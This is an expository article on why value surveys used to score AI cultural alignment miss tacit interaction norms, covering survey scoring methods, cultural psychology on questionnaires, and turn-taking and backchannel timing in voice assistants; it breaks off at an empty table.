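# Unspoken cultural norms of interaction in AI systems, and why value surveys miss them

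## What value surveys measure and how they are used on AI

Cultural alignment is how closely an AI system's answers or conduct match those of a particular cultural group. Researchers study it mostly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They often give a model the questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with people's answers. This method captures what people say they believe but misses much of what they do by habit, such as how long they chat before getting to business or how openly they correct a stranger. People who say they believe the same things can have conflicting habits.

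In *Communication of respect in interethnic service encounters*, Bailey (1997) found such a clash in video of 25 encounters in American liquor stores between immigrant Korean storekeepers and their Korean and African American customers. In an imagined example, a customer mentions that he has just started a new job and waits for a reply, but the storekeeper only names the price and hands over the change. Many African Americans took this kind of restraint as a sign of racism, while many storekeepers took the friendlier manner of their African American customers as a disrespectful imposition. If a pollster had asked whether respect matters, both groups would very likely have said yes.

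Habit only partly explains the conflict. Bailey later also attributed it to American social inequality in *Communicative behaviour and conflict between African-American customers and Korean immigrant retailers* (2000). In *Achieving friendly interactions* (2005), Ryoo argued that researchers' attention to conflict had obscured the many good-natured encounters between the two groups.

A value survey is a questionnaire on which people rate or rank what they believe or consider important. An interaction norm is a shared expectation about how to conduct an exchange, such as when to speak, how near to stand, or how often to refuse an offer. Many of these are tacit norms, which people follow by habit and rarely notice or put into words. The storekeeper may have noticed his own only when a customer broke it. An alignment target is the description, data or reward signal that sets how an AI system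 ought to behave. If developers train a model on survey answers, those answers become an alignment target, and the target lacks whatever the questionnaire omits.

### The surveys

The best-known value survey is the World Values Survey. Since 1981, its network of social scientists has run representative national surveys in almost 100 countries on topics including religion, authority, family and politics. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the answers to two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion and authority, to secular-rational values, which give them less weight. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put personal freedom and tolerance first. Together, the two dimensions account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on ten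 indicators, so each country can be plotted as a single point on a two-dimensional map.

A language model's survey answers can also be placed on the map. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked the model Gemma 4 31B to answer as a typical human, and its answers fell in the Catholic European zone. Asking it to answer as the average person of a named country moved its answers only part of the way to that country's position, and its simulated respondents clustered far more tightly than the real ones.

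The European Social Survey, which began in 2002, covers fewer countries. It includes a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each item describes a fictional person, and the respondent picks one of six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One of these people thinks it is important to always behave properly. Bailey's storekeeper and his customer could both choose "very much like me" for that item and mean opposite things by "properly". Another item mentions respect, but it pairs getting respect with having people do what one says, which has little to do with small talk at a counter.

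Survey organisations sample by country, and most researchers who test AI systems have used country as a proxy for culture. The proxy is rough. Bailey's two groups lived in the same country, and an American average would blend them. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this variation using Re³Culture, a dataset of questionnaire answers and written judgements on concrete situations from more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the distance between demographic groups within one culture was 0.306 on the researchers' measure, not much less than the 0.354 between whole cultures.

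### How researchers score a model

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) is a recent and unusually thorough example of the scoring procedure. It uses the eleventh wave of the European Social Survey, for which interviewers questioned 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. It includes all 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions that were not specific to one country. These cover topics such as trust, climate change, income differences, gender equality, and the rights of gay men and lesbians, and they include the 21 Schwartz portraits. In one question, people agree or disagree that obedience and respect for authority are the most important things for children to learn.

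They then put the questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each prompt contained the survey question, in English, followed by an instruction to answer with a whole number on the survey's scale and an explanation of the scale's two ends. The researchers did not specify a country or persona, so the answers reflect each model's default. Because a model can answer differently each time, they repeated every question 20 times and kept the most frequent answer. They excluded eight questions that at least one model refused all 20 times.

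For each question, the score compares one person with one model:

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of answer options

Suppose a respondent chooses 2 on a six-option item and the model's most frequent answer is 4. The gap is 2, and the score is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. A person's alignment with the model is their average score over all questions, and a group's alignment is the average over its members. The formula treats every step on the scale as equally large, so moving from "agree strongly" to "agree" counts as much as moving from "agree" to a neutral answer.

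Over the whole sample, the ten models scored between 0.581 and 0.745, but these scores are not a reliable ranking. A model that always answers in the middle of the scale is never very far from anybody, and Wightman and colleagues single out the two highest scorers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, for tending to answer there. The scores also shifted when the researchers resampled the models' 20 answers. They conclude that a particular score means little by itself, but that the gaps between groups of people are stable.

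Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away, with a difference of about 0.09. People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs were closer than others, and Protestants were about 0.05 closer than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Reweighting the samples to give every country a similar social make-up barely changed the differences between countries, so country matters in its own right. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in individual scores, and country combined with 15 social characteristics explained between 28 and 43 percent. On the Schwartz portraits alone, country explained a smaller share for most models, so the choice of questions affects how closely culture seems to follow nationality.

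### What surveys do well

Surveys provide evidence on values at a far larger scale than any other source. The European Social Survey uses samples meant to cover everyone aged 15 and over in private households, with weights to correct for nonresponse. A chatbot company's users or a panel of paid annotators are not sampled this way. The survey data already exist, and testing a model against them takes about a thousand short prompts. For Re³Culture, by contrast, Yao and colleagues paid local firms between about $15 and $28.50 for each hour of a participant's time, and covered only four countries.

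Fixed wording also allows comparison across places and years, within limits. Wightman and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the short Schwartz questionnaire reasonably comparable across European countries, but the World Values Survey's value scales hard to compare outside rich post-industrial democracies. They chose a different survey partly because models have probably been trained on the World Values Survey's questions and published results.

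Surveys also focus almost entirely on values, unlike preference data, in which people pick the better of two chatbot replies. Yao and colleagues looked at the reasons people gave for such choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the values in the reply, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. Survey answers can also give a model information that a country's name does not. Abels and colleagues turned individual respondents' answers into short written descriptions and had models answer other questions in character. This predicted national averages better than using a country label, with the largest improvement for countries such as Ghana that are poorly represented in training data. A survey is the right instrument for finding out whose professed opinions a model's answers resemble.

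### The same score and different conduct

A value survey may not show how a model will treat people. In an invented example, two models, A and B, respond to three of the six-option portraits: the person who values modesty, the one who listens to people unlike herself, and the one who behaves properly. A respondent answers 3, 2 and 2. Both models answer 2, 2 and 3, so each scores 0.83, 1 and 0.83, for an average of 0.89.

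Suppose a user asks for help with a speech for her manager's retirement. She writes that he joined the firm in 1987, but the staff record she has pasted in says 1978. Model A first tells her that the year is wrong and then writes the speech. Model B writes the speech with the correct year and suggests at the end that she check the date against the record. Both get the year right, and someone could defend either as respectful, since A treats her as able to take a correction and B spares her the embarrassment of one. Some users would find A rude, while others would find B evasive, or would miss the note and repeat the error in front of the whole office. The shared 0.89 doesn't show which model suits which user, because none of the three items concerns how to correct someone.

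Language models show a gap between the values they state and the choices they make. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) had six models state their values and then select actions in scenarios spanning 12 cultures and 11 topics, such as health and religion. The stated values predicted the actions poorly, and the size of the gap varied by value, culture and topic. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten frontier models with 47 people. The models' average answers closely tracked the human averages, both on a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire (a correlation of 0.91) and in scenarios (0.99), but the models' questionnaire answers were only weakly related to their own choices in the scenarios. Models can therefore match human survey answers well even when their own answers are a poor guide to their choices. Both experiments test which value a model puts first in a written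 dilemma, so a model could pass them while correcting every user in the same blunt way.

People's questionnaire answers do not predict their own judgements well either. Yao and colleagues tested whether each participant's Schwartz profile could predict how that person ranked values in a concrete situation. The profile gave the right order about 53 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since a language model translated the participants' own value labels into Schwartz's ten categories. But priorities also changed with the subject. Participants put conformity above self-direction in questions of law and social justice, but put self-direction first by three to one in questions about their own lives.

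Re³Culture attempts to improve on questionnaires by collecting judgements in context. Yao and colleagues expressly confine it to values and norms grounded in values, and include communication and conventions only where they bear on a value judgement. A language model sorted the candidate questions, and the researchers kept those in which values still had to settle the central judgement or action. They discarded those in which the stance and main action were already fixed and only communication, framing, presentation or implementation remained. The retirement speech would fall into the discarded group, because the year needs correcting and the only open question is how to tell her. This selection is sensible for a study of values, but a developer who used the dataset as an alignment target would get guidance on tact only incidentally, from the way participants worded their replies.

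Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, go further and argue that matching survey statistics "goes astray" as a test of cultural alignment. Their main reason is that such studies sort people by class, education and similar categories, but what a group regards as its own culture often cuts across these. For example, people in Portugal love fado, the national song tradition, whatever their schooling. They also object that the method implies a model can fit at most one culture. This is true of a model's default answers, which cannot match Swedes and Bulgarians at once, but the objection is weaker when researchers tell the model whom to answer for, as Abels and colleagues did. The fado example does show that surveys can miss shared tastes, but it isn't evidence about manners.

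Branco and colleagues instead built a test of 327 questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, such as who the first king was. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36 percent correctly when given only the question and 78 percent when also told to assume a Portuguese context, so the test does reveal something about the model's defaults. But Branco and colleagues allowed only factual questions with a single correct answer, which excludes questions such as how to tell a user that she has the year wrong. They also set aside an existing test of Persian ritual politeness as too narrow for their purpose.

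## Psychologists' evidence that questionnaires miss cultural habits

Cultural psychologists had trouble with questionnaires long before anyone gave one to a language model. Much of their research compares individualists, who put their own goals before their group's, with collectivists, who put the group's goals first or don't distinguish between the two. Researchers usually expect North Americans to be more individualistic and East Asians more collectivistic. In 2002, the psychologists Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier pooled survey results from around the world and found little sign of this difference in Japan and Korea. Respondents there rated themselves just as collectivistic as Americans did, and Americans scored only slightly higher on individualism.

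Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) found the same puzzle in a smaller search of their own, described in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales*. A Likert scale is the row of options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of 76 comparisons between East Asians and North Americans, 42 went in the expected direction and 34 went the other way, which is no better than chance.

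The expectation may have been wrong. The psychologists Takano and Osaka considered Japanese collectivism a stereotype left over from the decades between the Meiji Restoration and the Second World War, when unusual circumstances pushed Japanese people to act together. Their colleague Matsumoto suggested that Japan had since lost most of its collectivist heritage. The other possibility is that the difference is real and the questionnaires missed it.

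### Kitayama's argument

In *Culture and Basic Psychological Processes* (2002), a reply to the meta-analysis, the cultural psychologist Shinobu Kitayama blamed the questionnaires. He argued that much of culture lies in what people do in everyday situations, which they cannot report well on a rating scale.

Questionnaires miss cultural habits partly because people do not notice what everyone around them does. In Japan, for example, people often hesitate before saying what they want, while North Americans routinely state a preference. A woman who grew up among people who hesitate sees nothing unusual in her own hesitation, so she has little reason to agree with a statement such as "I am a hesitant person". Habits like hers are tacit norms. *A Cultural Task Analysis of Implicit Independence* (Kitayama, Park and colleagues, 2009) notes that Japanese people may take an American visitor's self-expression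 for extreme immaturity, while Americans may take a Japanese visitor's self-effacement for lying.

People also associate different behavior with the same abstract word. Two hosts might both strongly agree that a good host is considerate. One asks her guest what he would like to drink and brings him that, while the other works out what he would probably like and serves it, to spare him from asking. Their questionnaire answers match, yet each might find the other's manners a little odd, much as Bailey's storekeepers and customers clashed over respect.

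Finally, people rate themselves against their neighbours. A Japanese man who calls himself outspoken probably means outspoken for Japan. This distortion, called the reference-group effect, hides differences between societies because people in each society judge themselves by a local standard.

### The American South, and Chinese and American values

Kitayama took some of his evidence from research on honour in the United States. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had found that Southerners and Northerners behave differently when honour is at stake, but Kitayama reports that these differences did not appear in answers to questions from the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade. Heine and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Nisbett and Cohen's own work. Southerners and Northerners differed only weakly in their stated attitudes to physical aggression, but archives, field studies, physiological measures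 and observed behaviour all showed larger differences.

The failure of one set of questions doesn't prove that every set would fail. Values can also vary more than habits. In *Ethos of Independence Across Regions in the United States*, Kitayama, Conway and colleagues (2010) argue that Americans across the country share many everyday practices and mental habits, while their explicitly held values vary considerably by region. A researcher who has measured either values or habits therefore cannot assume that the other follows the same pattern.

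In *Validity problems comparing values across cultures and possible solutions*, Peng, Nisbett and Wong (1997) judged comparisons of values against the opinions of experts on the cultures being compared. When Chinese and American participants rated abstract values, their ratings bore almost no relation to what the experts predicted. When participants instead chose between courses of action in concrete scenarios, the results matched the experts' judgement.

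Peng and colleagues suggested that the ratings may have performed poorly because people compare themselves with their neighbours, and also because they value what they lack. Chinese participants in Singapore valued "choosing own goals" more than Americans did, but valued "humility" less. Someone who took these answers as descriptions of behaviour would expect the Americans to be humbler and the Singaporeans to be more self-directed.

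The Schwartz questionnaire, whose short form researchers now use to score language models, has produced similar surprises. Heine and colleagues point out that in Schwartz's 1994 results, Americans ranked ahead of Japanese on a scale that included politeness, self-discipline and honouring elders. A developer who used that ranking to set how deferential an assistant should be would make it more deferential to Americans than to Japanese. The ranking may still accurately record what people say is important to them.

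Experts are a debatable standard, since they may share the stereotypes that Takano and Osaka had in mind. Heine and colleagues concede that experts have biases but argue that a doubtful standard is better than none. They also looked for the reference-group effect in ways that did not depend on experts.

### Measuring oneself against the neighbours

Some invented numbers show how the effect works. Suppose that people in town A speak up on 7 out of 10 occasions when they think a colleague is wrong, while people in town B do so on 4 out of 10. A questionnaire asks everyone to rate the statement "I say so when I disagree" from 1 to 7. People answer 4 if they speak up about as often as their neighbours, and move one point for each occasion above or below that:

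rating = 4 + (own occasions − local average)

Alice lives in A, speaks up 6 times out of 10, and rates her directness 3. Bruno lives in B, speaks up 5 times out of 10, and rates his 5. Alice is more direct than Bruno but rates herself lower. The average rating is 4 in both towns, so the ratings don't show the average difference between the towns, which is three occasions in ten.

Real answers are less extreme, because people also judge themselves by introspection, which depends little on comparison. Suppose people's standard is 80 percent the local average and 20 percent a common benchmark of 5.5 occasions. The standard is then 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 6.7 in A and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 4.3 in B. The average rating is 4.3 in A and 3.7 in B. The towns are in the right order again, but the gap is 0.6 points instead of the 3 that a shared standard would give. Bruno still outscores Alice, by 4.7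 to 3.3.

Rating scales still work for comparing people in the same town. A neighbour of Alice's who speaks up 8 times out of 10 correctly scores two points higher than she does. Heine and colleagues therefore defend rating scales for comparing people who share a reference group, and object only to comparing the averages of groups that don't share one. Researchers who score a language model against several countries' answers make the second kind of comparison, because they treat a 5 as the same answer in every country. The model's own answer is even harder to interpret, because a model has no neighbours and it is unclear whose standard its 5 reflects.

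To test for the effect, Heine and colleagues used the Singelis scale, a common questionnaire that measures how much people define themselves by their own traits and preferences (independence) and by their relationships and roles (interdependence). One statement reads "I am comfortable with being singled out for praise or rewards", and another concerns harmony within one's group. Fourteen university specialists on Japan, none of them psychologists, judged whether each of 23 statements from the scale was truer of Japanese or of North Americans. For every statement, most of them gave the expected answer, and for 16 they were nearly or completely unanimous.

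The researchers then recruited people who knew both countries: 27 Canadians of European descent who had taught English in Japan, and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person filled in the scale in its usual form, then compared themselves with "most Japanese" and with "most North Americans". On the 16 agreed statements, the expected difference between the two groups accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in the usual form and 31 percent when people compared themselves with the other culture. When they compared themselves with their compatriots, the difference reversed.

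Heine and colleagues acknowledge that naming a nationality invites people to answer from stereotypes, so they also went back to questionnaires that had mentioned no comparison group. These came from 1,164 Canadians and 551 Japanese, nearly all students. Within Canada, people of Asian descent described themselves as less independent and more interdependent than people of European descent did. Within Japan, students who had never spent time in a Western country described themselves as less independent and more interdependent than those who had. But Canadians scored higher than Japanese on both independence and interdependence, even though this pattern should have been strongest between the two countries.

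Stereotypes of the Japanese seem unlikely to have produced that pattern. However, the differences within each country were small, accounting for no more than 4 percent of the variation. Students who choose to go abroad may also be unusually independent before they leave, in which case the Japanese half of the result provides little evidence about the influence of Western life. This is less of a problem for the Canadian half, because many of the Asian Canadians were born in Canada or moved there too young to have had much say in the decision.

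### Five tasks in four countries

People may describe their own habits inaccurately, but researchers can look for the habits without asking people to describe themselves. Kitayama and colleagues tried this in a 2009 study of 94 American, 95 British, 125 German and 122 Japanese undergraduates. They wanted to know whether Americans, with their history of settling a frontier, are more independent than Western Europeans. They called their five measures implicit because each was meant to pick up a habit of thinking or feeling rather than a belief about oneself.

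The first measured how people explain behaviour. Students read four short stories, including one about a surgeon who covers up a serious mistake, and rated how much the person's character and circumstances had each influenced the action. Giving more weight to character counted as independent.

In the test of attention, students looked for five seconds at a square with a line inside it, then turned to an empty square that could be larger, smaller or the same size. In one version, they had to draw a line as long as the original. In the other, the line had to fill the same proportion of the new square. People who focus narrowly on the line should do relatively well at the first version, and people who take in the line together with its frame should do relatively well at the second.

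Two measures concerned emotion. Students recalled the last time they had been in each of ten ordinary situations, such as a traffic jam or a pleasant time with friends, and rated how strongly they had felt various emotions. Pride, anger and similar feelings counted as independent because they arise when people achieve or fail to achieve personal goals. Friendly feelings, guilt and shame counted as interdependent. The second measure, based on the same ratings, was whether each student's happiness correlated more strongly with pride or with closeness to others. The Japanese figures for both measures came from an earlier study of 55 students in Kyoto.

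For the last measure, students drew their social network, using one circle for themselves and one for each friend. The researchers measured the circles and asked no further questions. Americans drew their own circle about 6 mm wider than their friends' circles on average, Germans 4.5 mm and British students 3 mm. Japanese students drew their own circle no larger than their friends'.

The table gives the results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A positive figure means the first country named was more independent.

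| Measure | US and Japan | UK and Japan | Germany and Japan | US and UK | US and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining behaviour by character | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Narrow attention | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Independent emotions | 1.47 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Happiness tied to personal success | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Size of one's own circle | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
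| Average | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Americans were more independent than Japanese on every measure. The British and Germans fell in between on every measure except the first, where they were similar to Americans. They hardly differed from each other, with an average d of 0.02.

The same students also filled in the Singelis scale, and their answers put the countries in a quite different order. Subtracting each group's interdependence rating from its independence rating gives 0.57 for Germans, 0.30 for Japanese, 0.00 for the British and −0.01 for Americans. Americans gave themselves the highest interdependence ratings of the four groups, and Japanese students gave themselves the lowest. Kitayama and colleagues suggest that people form habits in early childhood but pick up beliefs about themselves later and more haphazardly. A Japanese teenager may adopt a Western ideal of individualism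 and go on thinking and acting much as before.

The tasks gave more consistent results than the questionnaire, but this contrast is less striking than it looks. Kitayama and colleagues chose five tendencies that earlier research had already linked to independence, mostly by comparing Americans with East Asians, so it is not very surprising that the tasks separated Americans from Japanese again. Nobody had selected the Singelis scale in that way. The European results are a better test because little was known about where Europeans would fall.

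The five tasks measure attention, explanations of behaviour, emotion and self-image. None involves an exchange between two people, so the study did not test how people take turns, interrupt a speaker or defer to a professor. The results support the general claim that habits can differ where self-descriptions do not, but a developer cannot use them to decide how long a voice assistant should wait before it speaks.

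### Objections from situations and from individuals

Oyserman, Kemmelmeier and Coon (2002), in *Cultural Psychology, A New Look*, answered Kitayama and three other commentators. They agreed that the model of individualism and collectivism had limitations, but kept it as a way to organise the debate about culture and the mind. They emphasised situations, arguing that some reward a focus on oneself and others a focus on the group, so human minds have probably adapted to think both ways.

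A few years later, Oyserman applied this to differences between cultures in *High Power, Low Power, and Equality*, arguing that both ways of thinking are available everywhere, but cultures differ in how many situations bring each one to mind. Once one comes to mind, its effects are the same in every society. Some experiments support this. People pay narrower attention when researchers have just reminded them of their uniqueness, and broader attention when reminded of their similarity to others.

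Oyserman's view counts against general questionnaires as much as Kitayama's does, but the reason is that people's behavior varies with the situation. A man may interrupt his brother all evening but wait in silence for his manager to finish a sentence. If a questionnaire asks whether he lets other people finish, he has to average the two behaviors or pick one. On Oyserman's view, the question should name the situation. Kitayama would add that the man may misjudge his behavior in either situation.

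In 2009, Kitayama and colleagues used their results to argue against this account. If the idea of independence calls up a set of habits, people who endorse the idea should show the habits, and people who show one habit should show the others. They found neither pattern. Across the four countries, they calculated 51 correlations among the five tasks and the Singelis scale; 27 were positive, 24 were negative, and the average was 0.01. An American who drew a large circle for himself was no more likely than other Americans to explain behaviour by character.

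Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2010), in *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences*, found the same with a larger set of measures, ten of independence and interdependence and ten of thinking style. The measures of independence and interdependence distinguished between groups as expected but had negligible correlations with one another, and the results for thinking style were similar. Kitayama also worked on this study, so it is not an independent check.

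These results are a problem for Kitayama too. Psychologists normally expect five tests of one trait to correlate, and if they do not, the trait may not exist. Unreliable tests are an unlikely explanation, because a separate group of 41 Chinese students took the tasks twice, about three weeks apart, and their results were fairly stable on everything except the happiness measure. Kitayama and colleagues propose that each person pursues the culture's ideal in a personal way. One American might become independent by being unusual and another by promoting herself, and each acquires the habits that go with that route. The researchers say they had not fully anticipated the zero correlations, so this explanation still needs its own test.

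The zero correlations also weaken part of the case against questionnaires. The Singelis scale did not predict how individuals did on the five tasks, but the tasks did not predict one another any better. Only the strange ranking of countries is evidence against the scale in particular.

Even with an accurate description of a group's habits, developers cannot tell which of them a particular user has, and learning one of a user's habits may reveal nothing about the rest. For example, an assistant that notices a Japanese user's long pauses should not conclude that he also wants criticism to be indirect.

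Kitayama has since revised his view of what such tasks can measure. Kitayama and Salvador (2024), in *Cultural Psychology*, argue that no fixed list of behaviours marks independence everywhere. The same tendency, such as showing emotion openly or thinking analytically, can serve personal independence in one culture and ties to other people in another. They describe an argumentative form of interdependence in South Asia, for example. If they are right, the five tasks from 2009 suit comparisons between the West and Japan but may mislead elsewhere. Researchers still have to interpret the behaviour they observe, for instance by finding out what arguing means to the people who argue.

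### What better questions can and cannot fix

Better questionnaires can reduce several of these problems. The reference-group effect shrinks when everyone uses the same standard, which researchers can arrange by naming a comparison group or asking for something countable. In the invented towns, "On how many of the last ten occasions did you speak up?" would recover the true difference if people remembered correctly. Abstract words are less ambiguous when the question describes the conduct they refer to. Researchers could replace a question about considerate hosts with a choice between a host who asks the guest what he wants and one who anticipates it. Peng and colleagues' questionnaire used scenarios in a similar way.

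Even the 2009 study relied heavily on ratings. Students used seven-point scales to explain the surgeon's behaviour and, in two other measures, six-point scales to report their emotions. These three measures differ from the Singelis scale mainly because students answered about particular episodes rather than about what kind of people they are. Only the line and circle tasks used no ratings. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against general self-description than against asking people questions.

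Some surveys do track habits. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede surveyed IBM employees in 40 countries about their work, and his individualism scores put the United States first and many Asian and Latin American countries near the bottom. The scores correlate with whether a country's main language lets speakers leave out pronouns such as "I", a habit he had not asked about. Heine and colleagues suspect that working for IBM helped by giving the employees a common point of comparison. They also doubt that his questions, one of which was about ventilation and lighting, measure individualism, so it is not clear why the survey picked up a cultural difference.

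Kitayama's point about attention is the one that applies to every questionnaire, because no rewording helps if the respondent has never noticed the habit. People can often say whether they would correct their manager in front of others, because they can imagine the scene and have probably worried about something like it. But they can hardly say how many tenths of a second they wait before answering a question, or how often they murmur agreement while someone else is talking. To learn about these habits, researchers have to record or watch people. Most interaction norms probably lie between these two cases, and a well-chosen scenario will capture some of them.

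### Language models' stated values and their choices

The experiments that found a gap between language models' stated values and their choices used scenarios, much as Peng and colleagues did with people. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* asked a model to suppose that it came from a particular country and to choose between two actions. The forced choice makes stated values and actions easy to compare, but it ignores degrees of agreement.

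*Knowing But Not Doing* measured the gap in both people and models. The average correlation between the values in their questionnaire answers and the values in their choices was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. Squaring these figures shows that the two measures share about 17 percent of their variation in people and 10 percent in models.

The models also made very similar choices. Across the study's 3,000 real-world dilemmas, the correlation between any two models' value choices was at least 0.99, so a questionnaire that detected differences between the models would have been a poor guide to how much their choices differed.

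People's stated values match their choices only a little better than models' do, at least on these materials. Training a model to always choose as its questionnaire answers imply would make it more predictable than today's models, and in this respect less like the people whose culture it was supposed to fit.

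## Pauses, overlaps and listening sounds in voice assistants

How long to wait before answering is a tacit norm, but researchers can measure it from recordings. Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) did this for ten languages, including English, Danish, Japanese and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*. They were testing anthropologists' reports that the timing of ordinary conversation differs greatly between cultures, with long silences between speakers in some and everybody talking at once in others.

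### Ten languages on video

The researchers filmed informal conversations. The science writer Ed Yong (2016) reports in *How Turn-Taking and Short Gaps in Conversation Are Universal* that Stivers found some of her American participants by asking people sitting on a patio whether she could set up a camera. From the films, the team picked out yes-or-no questions and measured the time from the end of each question to the start of the response. This interval, called the turn gap, is negative if the second person starts before the first has finished.

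The average gap was 208 milliseconds, according to a summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the fastest, averaging 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, averaging 469. A few slow answers can pull up an average, and the medians differ less. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* quotes medians of 0 for both English and Japanese and 300 milliseconds for Danish and Lao.

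Stivers and colleagues found that speakers of all ten languages avoided talking over each other and kept silences short. In every language, people confirmed faster than they disconfirmed, and they responded sooner when the questioner was looking at them or when their response included a nod or head shake. The researchers concluded that cultures share one system and vary only in degree around it. This is evidence against the idea that cultures differ deeply in pacing, at least in casual talk.

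People need more than 600 milliseconds to plan even a short utterance (Levinson and Torreira, 2015, *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*). In the shared turn-taking system, a listener who replies after 200 milliseconds must therefore have predicted the end of the question and prepared an answer while still listening.

Yes-or-no questions are a narrow sample of conversation. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* describes a check on Dutch recordings that found no significant difference in timing between question-answer pairs and a random sample of other changes of speaker. In *From text to talk*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022) examined all 674,223 changes of speaker in two-person stretches of conversation in 24 languages. The average gap was 59 milliseconds, and most languages again fell within a narrow band. In 46 percent of cases, the next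 speaker started slightly before the previous one finished.

Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, may be an exception. *Expanded transition spaces* cites an average of 0.75 seconds between question and answer, well above the Danish figure. That average comes from only 62 pairs, and because the methods differed, the paper advises caution about comparing it with the ten languages.

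### Why a fifth of a second can seem rude

Stivers and colleagues suggest that anthropologists reported dramatic differences because people are very sensitive to small ones. Their measurements make this plausible. People everywhere say yes faster than no, so a listener has good reason to expect a no after a delay. Stivers told Yong that when someone hesitates over an invitation to the cinema, the person inviting them can add "...or not tonight?" before hearing the refusal.

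Suppose a Dane accepts an invitation from a Japanese friend after half a second, which is an ordinary pause in Denmark. The friend is used to hearing a yes almost at once, so she may take the extra 0.4 seconds as a sign that he doesn't really want to come. She will probably describe him as unenthusiastic and not mention the timing.

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld cite more direct evidence from a 2011 study by Roberts and colleagues, which found that people in different cultures all treat a silence as meaningful once it passes a few hundred milliseconds, though the exact threshold varies. So a small difference in timing could matter to a user. But many voice systems mistime their replies by much more than any cultural difference in the ten-language study. A system that waits a full second before replying is slower than the average reply in every language studied.

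### How a voice system decides when to speak

The simplest method is a silence threshold, where the system replies once the user has been silent for a set time, typically about one second. Inoue, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection* that this works badly because people tend to pause longer within their own turns than between turns. A long silence therefore often means that the speaker has more to say.

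In this invented example, Carla and David each pause ten times mid-sentence while talking to the same assistant. One of Carla's pauses is longer than half a second, and none is longer than a second. Seven of David's are longer than half a second, and three of those are longer than a second, but none reaches a second and a half.

| Silence threshold | Interruptions of Carla | Interruptions of David | Silence after every finished question |
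|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1 | 7 | 0.5 seconds |
| 1 second | 0 | 3 | 1 second |
| 1.5 seconds | 0 | 0 | 1.5 seconds |

No setting suits both of them. If the assistant waits half a second before replying, it keeps interrupting David. If it waits a second and a half, it interrupts nobody, but after every question Carla sits through a silence about seven times as long as the usual gap between human speakers, for no benefit. If most people in one country paused like Carla and most in another like David, the same product would seem polite in the first and pushy in the second. Its developers would have imposed one group's habit on the other by choosing a wait time, probably without thinking of it as an alignment target.

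A learned predictor uses more than silence. Inoue and colleagues studied one called voice activity projection, which takes in up to 20 seconds of sound from both speakers and forecasts who will speak during the next two seconds, updating the forecast 50 times a second. It divides those two seconds into four intervals. Each of the two people may be speaking or silent in each interval, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, and the model assigns a probability to each. If most of the probability falls on patterns in which the user goes on talking, the assistant should keep quiet even though the user has paused.

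Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time, as people do on the telephone. Moshi, an open model that many researchers build on, handles the user's speech and its own as parallel streams. *Full-Duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (Chen, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes another model, Diffuplex, which decides every 80 milliseconds whether to keep listening, start speaking, keep speaking, or stop. It learns these choices from recorded conversations, and no one sets a pause length by hand, so it picks up the speakers' timing along with any tacit norms they followed.

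### Listening sounds

A backchannel is a short sound such as "mhm" or "yeah" that shows a listener is following without taking over the turn. The frequency of backchannels varies more between languages than the gap between turns does. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld compared 100 stretches of conversation in Korean with 100 in English, each 80 seconds long and with one person doing most of the talking. Backchannels made up about 21 percent of turns in Korean and 8 or 9 percent in English. About 73 percent of Korean backchannels overlapped with the other person's speech, compared with 39 percent of English ones. An assistant with English habits might seem inattentive to a Korean user and might mistake the user's frequent "eung" for an attempt to interrupt.

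Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026), in *DuplexChat*, found a similar contrast between Japanese and English. They collected two-person podcast conversations, 132,723 hours in Japanese and 282,634 in English, to train full-duplex models. They used software to separate the two voices into different channels, then measured the timing in a random sample of about 900 Japanese and 700 English conversations. They counted a stretch of speech as a turn if it lasted at least a second or contained more than three words, and as a backchannel if it was shorter and fell inside the other person's turn.

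| Measure | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
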